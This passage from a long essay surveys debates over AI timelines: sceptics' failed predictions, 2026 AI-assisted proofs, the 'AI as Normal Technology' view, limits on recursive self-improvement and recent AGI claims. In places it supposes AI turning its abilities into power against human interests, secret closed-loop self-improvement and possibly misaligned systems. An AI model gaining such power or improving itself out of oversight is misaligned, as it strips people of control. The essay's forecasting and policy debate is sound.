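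Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks can't reason reliably with symbols. A child who has learned long multiplication can apply the same steps to numbers of any length. A neural network generalises from the examples it has seen, so without a calculator it makes more mistakes as the numbers get longer. Larger models make fewer such mistakes, but Marcus expects them to keep failing in unfamiliar cases. He favours "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with software that follows explicit rules.

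Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, objects to inferring general intelligence from single feats. In a 2017 essay he warned against confusing performance with competence. We can assume that a person who describes a photograph of people playing frisbee also knows roughly how far someone can throw a frisbee, but software might produce the same description without knowing this. Brooks also doubts that robots will learn to use their hands by watching more video. He thinks they need data from touch itself, because video contains no information about touch or force.

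Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, rejects the concept of AGI as a convenient fiction, according to NYU's *AGI's ETA*. On that view, more scale can't bring a system closer to AGI. Togelius is more worried that people will hand over so much of their thinking to AI that they have little room left to excel.

### AGI by another route

People can reject language models as a route to AGI without expecting AGI to arrive late. *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (金, 2026) gives Sutton's latest probabilities, which are for when people will understand intelligence at a deep level.

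| Researcher | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | AGI in about 5 years, revised from about 10 | 2025 |
| Sutton | 10% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, 50% by 2040; AGI in perhaps 5, 10 or 20 years | July 2026 |
| LeCun | 5 to 10 years if everything goes well, but probably much longer | by 2025 |
| Marcus | No AGI by the end of 2029 | 2022 |
| Brooks | No robot as intelligent as a dog before 2048 | 2018 |

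Chollet expects AGI fairly soon, and Sutton and LeCun think it is possible. Chollet's date is close to January 2030, Lifland's August forecast for an Automated Coder, though Lifland expects the methods Chollet rejects to produce it. Sutton has become more cautious than when he gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030.

These dates deserve the same suspicion as those of the AI companies' leaders, because Chollet, Sutton and LeCun have each founded a company to develop their own alternative. Their alternatives are quite different, so if there is a single missing piece, at most one of the three can have found it. They could all still be right that language models are not enough.

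### Predictions that failed

Sceptics have often said that language models were close to a limit, or would never learn some particular thing. Several of these predictions have turned out wrong:

- In January 2022, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. By 2023, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly.
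- In March 2022, Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much more capable than its predecessors.
- In 2023, LeCun argued that language models were doomed because their errors accumulate as they write. They have since learned to complete much longer tasks.
- In June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop launched a prize for solving ARC-AGI and said that progress towards AGI had stalled. In December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the puzzles, of which GPT-4o had solved about 5%.
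- In July 2026, Sutton said that methods based on human data had reached their limit and could not generate new knowledge, as 金 (2026) reports in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*. Language models solved several famous mathematical problems that autumn.

LeCun's argument that errors compound over long answers fails as a proof of impossibility because it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Under that assumption, a model with a chance e of making a mistake at each word has a (1 − e)^n chance of completing n words successfully. With one mistake per 10,000 words on average, an answer of 1,000 words succeeds about 90% of the time, but one of 100,000 words succeeds only about once in 22,000 attempts. In practice, models often detect their errors and go back, and other software can flag errors they miss.

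Marcus and Chollet have a better defence. They were mainly criticising the idea that companies could reach AGI by making the same kind of model larger, and o3 got its score from a new method, in which OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering. Chollet regarded o3 as a real advance. The new method's success supports their view that scale was not enough, but it is a poor basis for predicting that progress will halt, because "present methods" change every year as companies find missing pieces and add them.

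### The mathematics of 2026

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of the claim that language models only reproduce what people have written, because nobody has written the answers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) describes six months of results. In May, an OpenAI language model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. In October, it released hundreds of results at once.

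On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Experienced forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem before the end of the year.

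The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed the proof. They had to establish that the formal statement matches the ordinary one, that the code compiles and proves this statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The hypothesis is therefore proved, but the checks don't explain why it is true. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

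This makes it hard to judge how original the proof is. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Alpöge steered the search but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Even if every ingredient is old, people had failed to combine them for 167 years. In mathematics, the claim that these systems can't reason in new territory is now very hard to defend.

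### What the sceptics reply

The reply with the best record is that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check the answers. In September 2025, when Patel brought up AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that "the math problems are different" because a system can have the goal of finding a proof, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. Marcus (2026) makes the same point in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* and says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. LeCun said in October 2026, after the Navier–Stokes result was out, that AI only reproduces existing knowledge outside mathematics and software, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

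Sutton's July prediction is harder to defend. In the same speech he named AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns from its own attempts to prove theorems in Lean, as evidence that learning from experience works. On that view, rewards for correct proofs could explain why language models have become so good at mathematics. But Patel had suggested this combination, reinforcement learning on top of a language model, and Sutton had called language models the wrong place to start. He argued that researchers who begin with human knowledge always get locked into it. The results of 2026 are a strong counterexample, at least in mathematics.

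Marcus also gives much of the credit to Lean and its library, more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. He has long said that neural networks need help from symbolic software, so he did expect success to take this form. But a proof checker mostly rejects bad steps, and something else has to produce the good ones. And if a language model that uses a proof checker is the kind of hybrid Marcus wants, AI companies' present methods already include his remedy.

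Marcus also makes a new argument, that current AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis without human help, because Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude for months. That is a fair description of this proof, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write most of Anthropic's code. Brooks's older warning against inferring broad competence from performance on one task is more useful. We would expect a person who had proved the Riemann hypothesis to be able to plan a wedding, but Kai Williams points out that an AI that had proved it might not be able to.

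Sceptics predicted long before 2026 that robots would be weak, and they still are. Sutton cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things people find hard, such as chess, are easy for computers, while things any animal can do, such as moving around and making sense of what it sees, are hard for them. LeCun notes that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and no robot can do a task without being trained for it. This is good evidence that today's systems fall short of AGI, if AGI includes physical skills, but weaker evidence against the forecasts of automated AI research, which is mostly computer work.

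The lack of lasting memory could matter more, and Sutton also identified it well in advance. A research project can take months, and the people working on it get better at it as they go. Alpöge and Claude did work on one problem for months, but Alpöge is a person and could learn from everything they had tried.

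## Middle positions: large change without a sudden leap

Even if AI soon gains the lasting memory it lacks and can carry a research project through several months, the world might still take decades to change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most of the delay will come outside the laboratory, in turning a capable model into something people can rely on. Others, such as Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expect AI research itself to meet too much friction for a runaway loop of self-improvement.

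### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to change society as earlier general-purpose technologies did, through decisions that people and institutions make over decades, and they think people can and should stay in control of it. Narayanan compares the scale of the change to the Industrial Revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul. He therefore forecasts transformative AI, but on a much slower schedule than the bullish group.

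Economists and historians commonly divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor use four stages instead, because they want to separate a person's first use of a product from the reorganisation that lets a whole industry benefit. The slides for Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 talk at the World Bank, give each stage its own measure and its own speed limits:

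| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The last stretch of development is hard, and reliability lags behind ability |
| Early adoption | People build simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
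| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A breakthrough in methods speeds up only the first stage. The later stages also feed back into earlier ones, because developers learn what to fix only when people use a product, and people use it more once developers have fixed it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this loop to determine the pace of change.

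### A sepsis alarm in four stages

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors have the best chance of saving a patient if they treat it early. Methods for detecting it automatically have existed for years. A model can learn from old patient records which combinations of symptoms and test results tend to come before sepsis, and its developers can then test it on records kept out of training.

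Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, turned such a model into a product. Narayanan and Kapoor use it as an example of what can go wrong at this stage. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model was partly detecting cases they already suspected. That made it look accurate on old records but less useful as a warning.

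Hospitals adopted the tool quickly anyway, long before anyone knew whether it benefited patients. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had introduced it since 2017. The tool didn't need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, and no central body monitored how well it worked. A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* later found that it missed about two thirds of sepsis cases.

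Even an accurate alarm helps only if somebody acts on it. A hospital has to decide who receives the warnings, how many false alarms its staff can tolerate, and who is responsible when a doctor overrules the software. The team behind Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system at Duke University Hospital, planned these arrangements along with the model. Nurses there watch the risk scores and phone the emergency doctors. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech* points out that people who are good at building models often know less about how a hospital could use one.

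Better AI might have caught the mistake with the antibiotics, and it could suggest new staffing plans. But it could not make itself legally responsible for a patient or make the ward's tired staff trust another alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for a slow transformation depends on how much of the economy faces similar obstacles.

### Why they expect decades

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines through belts and gears. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one, kept everything else, and gained little. The large gains came when they realised that electricity could carry power to each machine separately, which let them rearrange the factory around a production line. They also had to hire, train and manage their workers differently. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison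 opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics.

One precedent can't establish how long AI will take. Companies can send new software to millions of users in a day, and AI can help people redesign their work in a way that electric motors could not. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agree that deployment is now nearly instant, but they distinguish it from diffusion, which depends on what people do with a product once they have it. For example, ChatGPT users had access to "thinking" models for almost a year while fewer than 1% used one on any given day.

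They also argue that learning is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, as better cars collected better data and that data improved the cars further. But this took more than two decades because developers could not put thousands of unsafe cars on the roads. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that much valuable work will resemble driving more than chess. Companies rarely write down everything their staff know, and they may not want to share what they do write down, so AI may have to learn some jobs separately in each organisation.

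Narayanan's research group has tried to measure how far reliability lags behind ability. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time. A company could then hand over those tasks and keep the rest. Or the agent might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so that somebody has to check everything. Benchmarks usually report the same score for both. The group also tested whether agents cope with small changes in their surroundings, know when they have failed, and fail in ways that people can repair. Among models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points, according to *What will be left for us to work on?*

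Software engineering is a demanding test of the theory, because AI is very good at programming and few laws restrict its use there. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, June 2026) describes the job as a sandwich. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then deliver something that works for the customer and that they can answer for. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up only about a third of the work before AI. If AI eliminated that third and left the rest unchanged, engineers would finish in two thirds of the time, making them only 1.5 times as productive.

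This explains well why companies still employ engineers when AI writes most of their code, but it is weaker support for the "and won't" in the title. Narayanan and Kapoor say better AI alone will not overcome the obstacles to automating the other two layers, but those layers include testing, planning and maintenance, which AI companies are also trying to automate. If AI took over half of the remaining work, engineers would be three times as productive, and demand for software would have to grow a great deal to keep them all employed. Narayanan thinks it will, because demand has grown after every earlier advance in programming.

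### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is misleading to picture intelligence as a scale with animals at the bottom, humans above them and AI eventually far above humans, as people who expect superintelligence often do. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Human biology has changed little since prehistoric times, but accumulated knowledge and tools now let people alter the planet's climate. To a visitor from the distant past, they would seem superintelligent. AI is another of these tools, so better AI also makes its users more capable. Narayanan therefore compares AI working alone with people who use AI, rather than with unaided people.

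A chess grandmaster working with a strong program can do little better than play whatever move it suggests, because fast calculation decides the game. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like this, and that many have limits more intelligence can't remove. Nobody can predict the exact weather a year ahead, for example, because tiny disturbances grow until they change the outcome. The two researchers therefore predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is narrower than a claim about persuasion in general, since an AI can change people's opinions without getting them to harm themselves.

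The mathematical results of 2026 are a problem for this part of the theory. OpenAI's model solved many open problems from a single prompt, so human mathematicians were evidently not close to any natural limit, and the person who wrote the prompt contributed little. In July, Narayanan had said language models seemed nowhere near the flashes of insight behind great discoveries, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas such as Erdős problems. Those exceptions became much more important that autumn. But even many proofs need not affect hospitals or factories quickly, so the argument about diffusion survives.

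Narayanan and Kapoor also base their approach to safety on the distinction between intelligence and power. In their account, humans lose control if AI first turns its abilities into power and then uses that power against human interests. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, training AI to share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to grow indefinitely, but they want to stop it from gaining power. They imagine an economy in which more and more human work consists of directing and checking AI.

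Competition could make human control hard to sustain. If an AI makes better decisions than a company's managers, the company will be tempted to let it decide, and its rivals may have to follow. Narayanan replies that governments should not allow AI systems to own companies and hire and fire people, because this would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy even if the systems were perfectly aligned. He admits that preventing it will take hard political work. His forecast of continued human control is therefore partly a statement of what he wants people to do. The original essay explicitly presents "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription.

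### Self-improvement with outside limits

*AI 2027* forecasts that the automation of AI research will change everything. Narayanan thinks this automation could happen and still leave most people's jobs intact. He distinguishes four achievements: recursive self-improvement, AI that resembles a human mind, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence. In his view, none of them guarantees any of the others.

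He also thinks "recursive self-improvement" covers very different things. An AI might generate thousands of small changes to a model's design, test them automatically and keep the ones that help. Researchers have built such systems, called AutoML, for years. Or an AI might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people in the worldwide research community. A company could truthfully say it had achieved the first while being far from the second.

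Even a superintelligence would face outside obstacles. If it invented a cancer drug, it would still have to find out whether the drug worked in people, and clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. A very capable AI might pick better candidates, so that fewer trials failed, but it could not learn a drug's five-year effects without waiting five years or finding a substitute that regulators accept.

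In September, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work it had automated. Narayanan responded on Substack by listing several things that people tend to confuse: handing tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to take over the tasks that people can specify clearly. People would then do the essential but hard-to-describe work between those tasks, and would still limit the speed of the whole process. He also points out that by most measures science as a whole has been slowing down while individual scientists have become more productive. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

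METR estimated in November that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. This is evidence that automation leads to faster progress at at least one company, but it doesn't show that faster progress will lead to an explosion.

Narayanan likes the human bottleneck because it gives people many chances to notice problems and intervene. A fully closed loop would remove those chances, so he suggests that governments regulate closed-loop self-improvement directly. He thinks this would be more practical than rules based on computing power or superintelligence. The bullish forecasters want something similar, though he doubts that the loop would produce what they fear.

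### Friction inside the loop

Lambert accepts more of the bullish case. He says AI is abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs, and he expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. But in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), he predicts that progress will in retrospect look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. A runaway loop requires each improved model to produce an even bigger improvement in the next, and Lambert thinks friction will use up too much of the gain for that to happen.

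Part of the friction comes from the difference between a measurable goal and a good model. Autoresearch, a tool by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, lets agents run experiments to reduce a model's prediction error. The agents do this well, but a model with lower error isn't necessarily more helpful to users. The best researchers have to make many ideas work together. Lambert says more than 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers the excitement about AutoML when he was a doctoral student, but says AutoML never changed his job.

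Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share p of a job can be split among n workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, then:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose agents can divide 90% of the work on a new model among themselves. Ten agents make the project 5.3 times as fast, and a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast. Even ten thousand can't make it ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before. Real agents may speed it up less than this, since copies of the same model tend to propose the same solutions. The people directing them also limit the speedup. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few researchers could think of 300 useful tasks for them every day.

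The remaining friction Lambert describes is political. Within an AI company, research has to compete with paying customers for chips, and the company's leaders decide which projects get them. He thinks they are unlikely to let an AI use billions of dollars' worth of computing power unsupervised.

Amdahl's law doesn't settle the dispute, however, because the ceiling depends entirely on p, and there is no ceiling if agents can do all the work. Kwa's simple model uses essentially the same relationship but still reaches almost complete automation, because AI's share of the work keeps growing in it. Lambert's argument depends on AI remaining unable to do some part of research. In September, Lambert (2026) said in *Where I stand on RSI* that he thought this part was coming up with hypotheses and building the intuition behind them. He could believe that designing and testing experiments would soon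 go ten times as fast, but not that this part would. Newer models did better than older ones in Anthropic's test of its models' research judgement, which gives some reason to doubt that AI will remain unable to do it.

Lambert sees AI mainly as a way to sustain progress when each improvement takes far more computing power than the last. He attributes some of the recent alarm to San Francisco's anxious culture, and some to companies running thousands of agents at once. The agents give these companies a large boost, but he considers the boost a fairly predictable result of spending more on computation, which people should not confuse with self-improvement. He is also quite unsure. He accepts that the companies may have made frightening breakthroughs they haven't published, and says a fundamental advance that took real imagination would change his mind.

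He also uses a summary by GPT-6 Astra to report forecasts that three AI researchers gave on Patel's podcast. Charlie O'Neill expected an AI that could do ordinary office work for a month at a time in one to two years, but thought it would take five to ten years for AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive. That order is the reverse of the one in *AI 2027*, where AI masters AI research first and most other jobs afterwards. O'Neill thinks the slow part is absorbing information and deciding which experiment to run next. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the tenfold gain would take about two years and that AI would surpass top experts at all computer work in three to four years.

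### The parts of the economy that AI does not speed up

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued in his February 2025 post *Why I Think AI Take-off Is Relatively Slow* that human bottlenecks become more important as AI becomes more productive. If AI gave drug companies ten times as many good ideas, the number of new medicines would depend on how fast regulators could approve them. He also pointed to what economists call the cost disease. When technology makes some goods cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on services that haven't become cheaper, such as health care and education. The slowest sectors therefore take up a growing share of the economy and hold back its average growth.

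Cowen guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. That is barely noticeable in any one year, but after 30 years the economy would be about 16% larger than otherwise. His argument is strongest for services that depend on permission or human company. It is weaker if AI can do the work of a teacher or doctor directly, because education and medicine would no longer be slow sectors.

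Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize to help automate work, see similar bottlenecks but expect a more dramatic outcome. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, they compared the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines did become much more powerful, but the revolution also needed changes in farming, transport, finance and law. Similarly, AI research needs chips and experiments as well as clever researchers, so a company that automated only the researchers would soon be limited by the other two.

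They expect AI to advance through broad automation instead. As AI takes over tasks in many industries, the revenue pays for more chips, and companies learn from its mistakes in real jobs. Erdil expected an AI that could do every remote job to arrive in about 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat earlier. But they think that if AI can eventually do nearly all work, the economy could grow explosively, because it could add workers by building more AI instead of waiting for the human population to grow.

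The acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence against them, since it suggests that automating research tasks speeds up progress well before AI has spread through the economy. But if Tadepalli is right that extra chips for experiments explain part of the acceleration, it fits their account better than the headline figure suggests.

Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, expected the same sort of delay in the agents themselves. He told Patel in October 2025 that people should speak of a decade of agents rather than the "year of agents". Agents at the time could not keep learning and were clumsy at using a computer. He had led the self-driving programme at Tesla, where he learned how much work separates an impressive demonstration from a dependable product. He described a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Each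 nine matters a great deal over a long task. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete 20 steps without a mistake about 82% of the time, compared with about 98% for one that gets 99.9% right.

Karpathy's estimate of a decade now looks too cautious for programming. Claude models were writing most of Anthropic's code within months of his interview, and he released autoresearch in early 2026. But his estimate was for an agent that could do the whole job of an employee or an intern, and autoresearch, however useful, is a tool for lowering a single metric and still some way from that.

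### Slower, but in the same direction

Williams counts Cowen, Erdil and Besiroglu, and Narayanan among his "responsible AI sceptics", but not people who dismiss AI as a fancy autocomplete or keep announcing that it is about to hit a wall. He thinks none of the group's arguments is decisive. At most, he says, they show that the bullish forecasters are wrong about the speed and scale of change. The strongest arguments are compatible with the direction of change those forecasters predict, so responsible sceptics have to admit that the forecasters might be right. Williams thinks that possibility should "weigh heavily on collective decision making".

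The researcher Richard Ngo, whom Lambert quotes, predicts something similar. Ngo doesn't expect superintelligence within the next eight years, but he thinks AI will advance so fast that people who argued for short timelines will seem to have been right.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, observed in her April 2025 essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that a forecast of human-level AI within 20 years used to be considered bold. By 2025, forecasters who expected it in 10 or 20 years were the cautious ones. Even LeCun's most hopeful forecast for AGI falls within a decade. Governments can spend ten years building a power station or reforming a school system, so these "long" timelines leave them little time to spare.

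Williams's description fits Lambert better than it fits Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They partly agree with *AI 2027* about the direction of change, since they expect AI's abilities to keep growing and think it may eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines did with most physical ones. But they picture people using that AI as a tool, whereas *AI 2027* describes AI that acts on its own behalf. They also warn that a compromise between the two views is hard to find because each depends on a different theory of how technology changes society. They say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

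The table compares the two middle views with the others. Narayanan and Kapoor have said what would change their minds, as has Lambert. For the bullish and sceptical views, the answers follow from the arguments made for them.

| | Bullish | Sceptical | Normal technology | Fast progress without a runaway loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI research run away? | Probably, once AI replaces research staff, perhaps in 2027 | Not with present methods | AI may improve itself, but this won't lead to superintelligence | No. AI speeds up research, but friction uses up much of the gain |
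| How soon does daily life change completely? | Soon after superintelligence, so perhaps by about 2030 | Only after a new approach works, often a decade or more away | Over several decades | Lambert expects upheaval within years; Cowen, Erdil and Besiroglu expect it to take decades |
| What is the bottleneck? | AI's research ability, and chips for experiments | An ability that AI lacks, such as continual learning | Reliability, organisations, laws and real-world testing | Research judgement, chips, money and the slow parts of the economy |
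| What would change their minds? | Research stops speeding up even though AI does more of it | A language model that keeps learning new skills as a person does | Strong AGI that companies develop and deploy within about a decade | A fundamental breakthrough that takes real imagination |

People move between these columns. Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI's inability to learn on the job made it less useful than its test scores suggested. Early in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. That November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months, and surpass experts in every field by 2030. He had watched AI's progress in areas where computers can check the answers and concluded that AI research would progress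 the same way. He still believes in the bottleneck, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* he calls it naive to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

### What the two sides agreed

In July 2025, researchers from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then helped Narayanan and Kapoor write a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

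The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they can, but faster and more cheaply. All five authors agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expected that when AI automates one task, people will move to another, and something else will limit the overall process. They also agreed that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the results will not be normal at all, but they disagreed about whether that could happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace.

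They made several other predictions together:

- By 2027 or 2028, AI might outscore the best humans on all the main benchmarks that companies were then using.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and early 2029 would look much like 2025.
- AI would be at least as important as the internet.

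On policy, they agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that companies should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no AI should have independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow the technology. They generally welcomed the spread of AI through the economy. All five thought that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, though two doubted that it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

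The predictions have held up less well than the policies. The *AI 2027* team accepted the prediction about 2029 "only barely", since their medians for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to replace a leading company's research staff in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with an uneventful 2029. The five had also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently by early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, OpenAI's October results contradicted that prediction more than two years before that date. Narayanan and Kapoor have less to retract, because they never treated success on tests and proofs as a guide to how quickly AI would replace people. They still expect humans to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

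### Whether "normal" is the right word, and whether the theory can fail

The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question. Some critics simply dislike the word "normal". Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* thinks the label is probably a misnomer, or at least very easy to misread.

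Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that powerful technologies normally have unpredictable effects, as cars and social media did. They admit that AI companions and the harm flattering chatbots can do surprised most observers. They say they would ideally have called the essay "AI as Technology", but that title would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence.

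Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the limits of human ability. Humans evolved for life on the African savanna, where precise forecasting brought no advantage, so he sees no reason why they should be near the maximum possible skill at it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they meant trained teams with good data and software, not human biology, and that the performance of such teams can keep rising as their tools improve.

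That answers Alexander's objection, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the latest AI, AI alone can win only when the people make its forecasts worse. The original wording, "simple automated tools", makes for a fairer contest that the AI could clearly win.

A more serious complaint is that nothing could prove the theory wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find it "almost tautological". Its core claims are that AI has its effects when people deploy it and that a long chain of causes separates a new ability from a change in society. They say that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change how sympathetic anyone is to this view. Narayanan also says the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, perhaps through self-improvement. This makes the theory hard to refute, because no new model counts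 against it and it makes an exception for the event its opponents predict.

They answer that their claim is deliberately weak and matters only because so many people in AI reject it. They accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful, and they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They are also turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular industries.

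So the theory is falsifiable, but its clearest test will come only after strong AGI has spread through the economy, when the change will already be obvious. One of Narayanan's smaller claims could be tested sooner. He says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that for now an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without human supervision. If hospitals or banks began to leave important decisions to a general-purpose agent, stopped checking its work, and made no more mistakes than before, one of the main reasons to expect decades of delay would be gone.

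## Whether current systems already count as AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We’re in the ‘AGI Era’ With Release of GPT-6 Astra* reported that he expected people to date the creation of AGI to "about this time" in a couple of years. OpenAI's launch posts were more careful, listing benchmark results without using the term AGI, as The Next Web (2026) noted.

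Three days after the launch of Astra, which was trained on Nvidia chips, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote without qualification that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot (2026) pointed out that this was his second such announcement of the year. The first, in March, cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the argument it set off about what the term means. Investors took little notice of the September announcement, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

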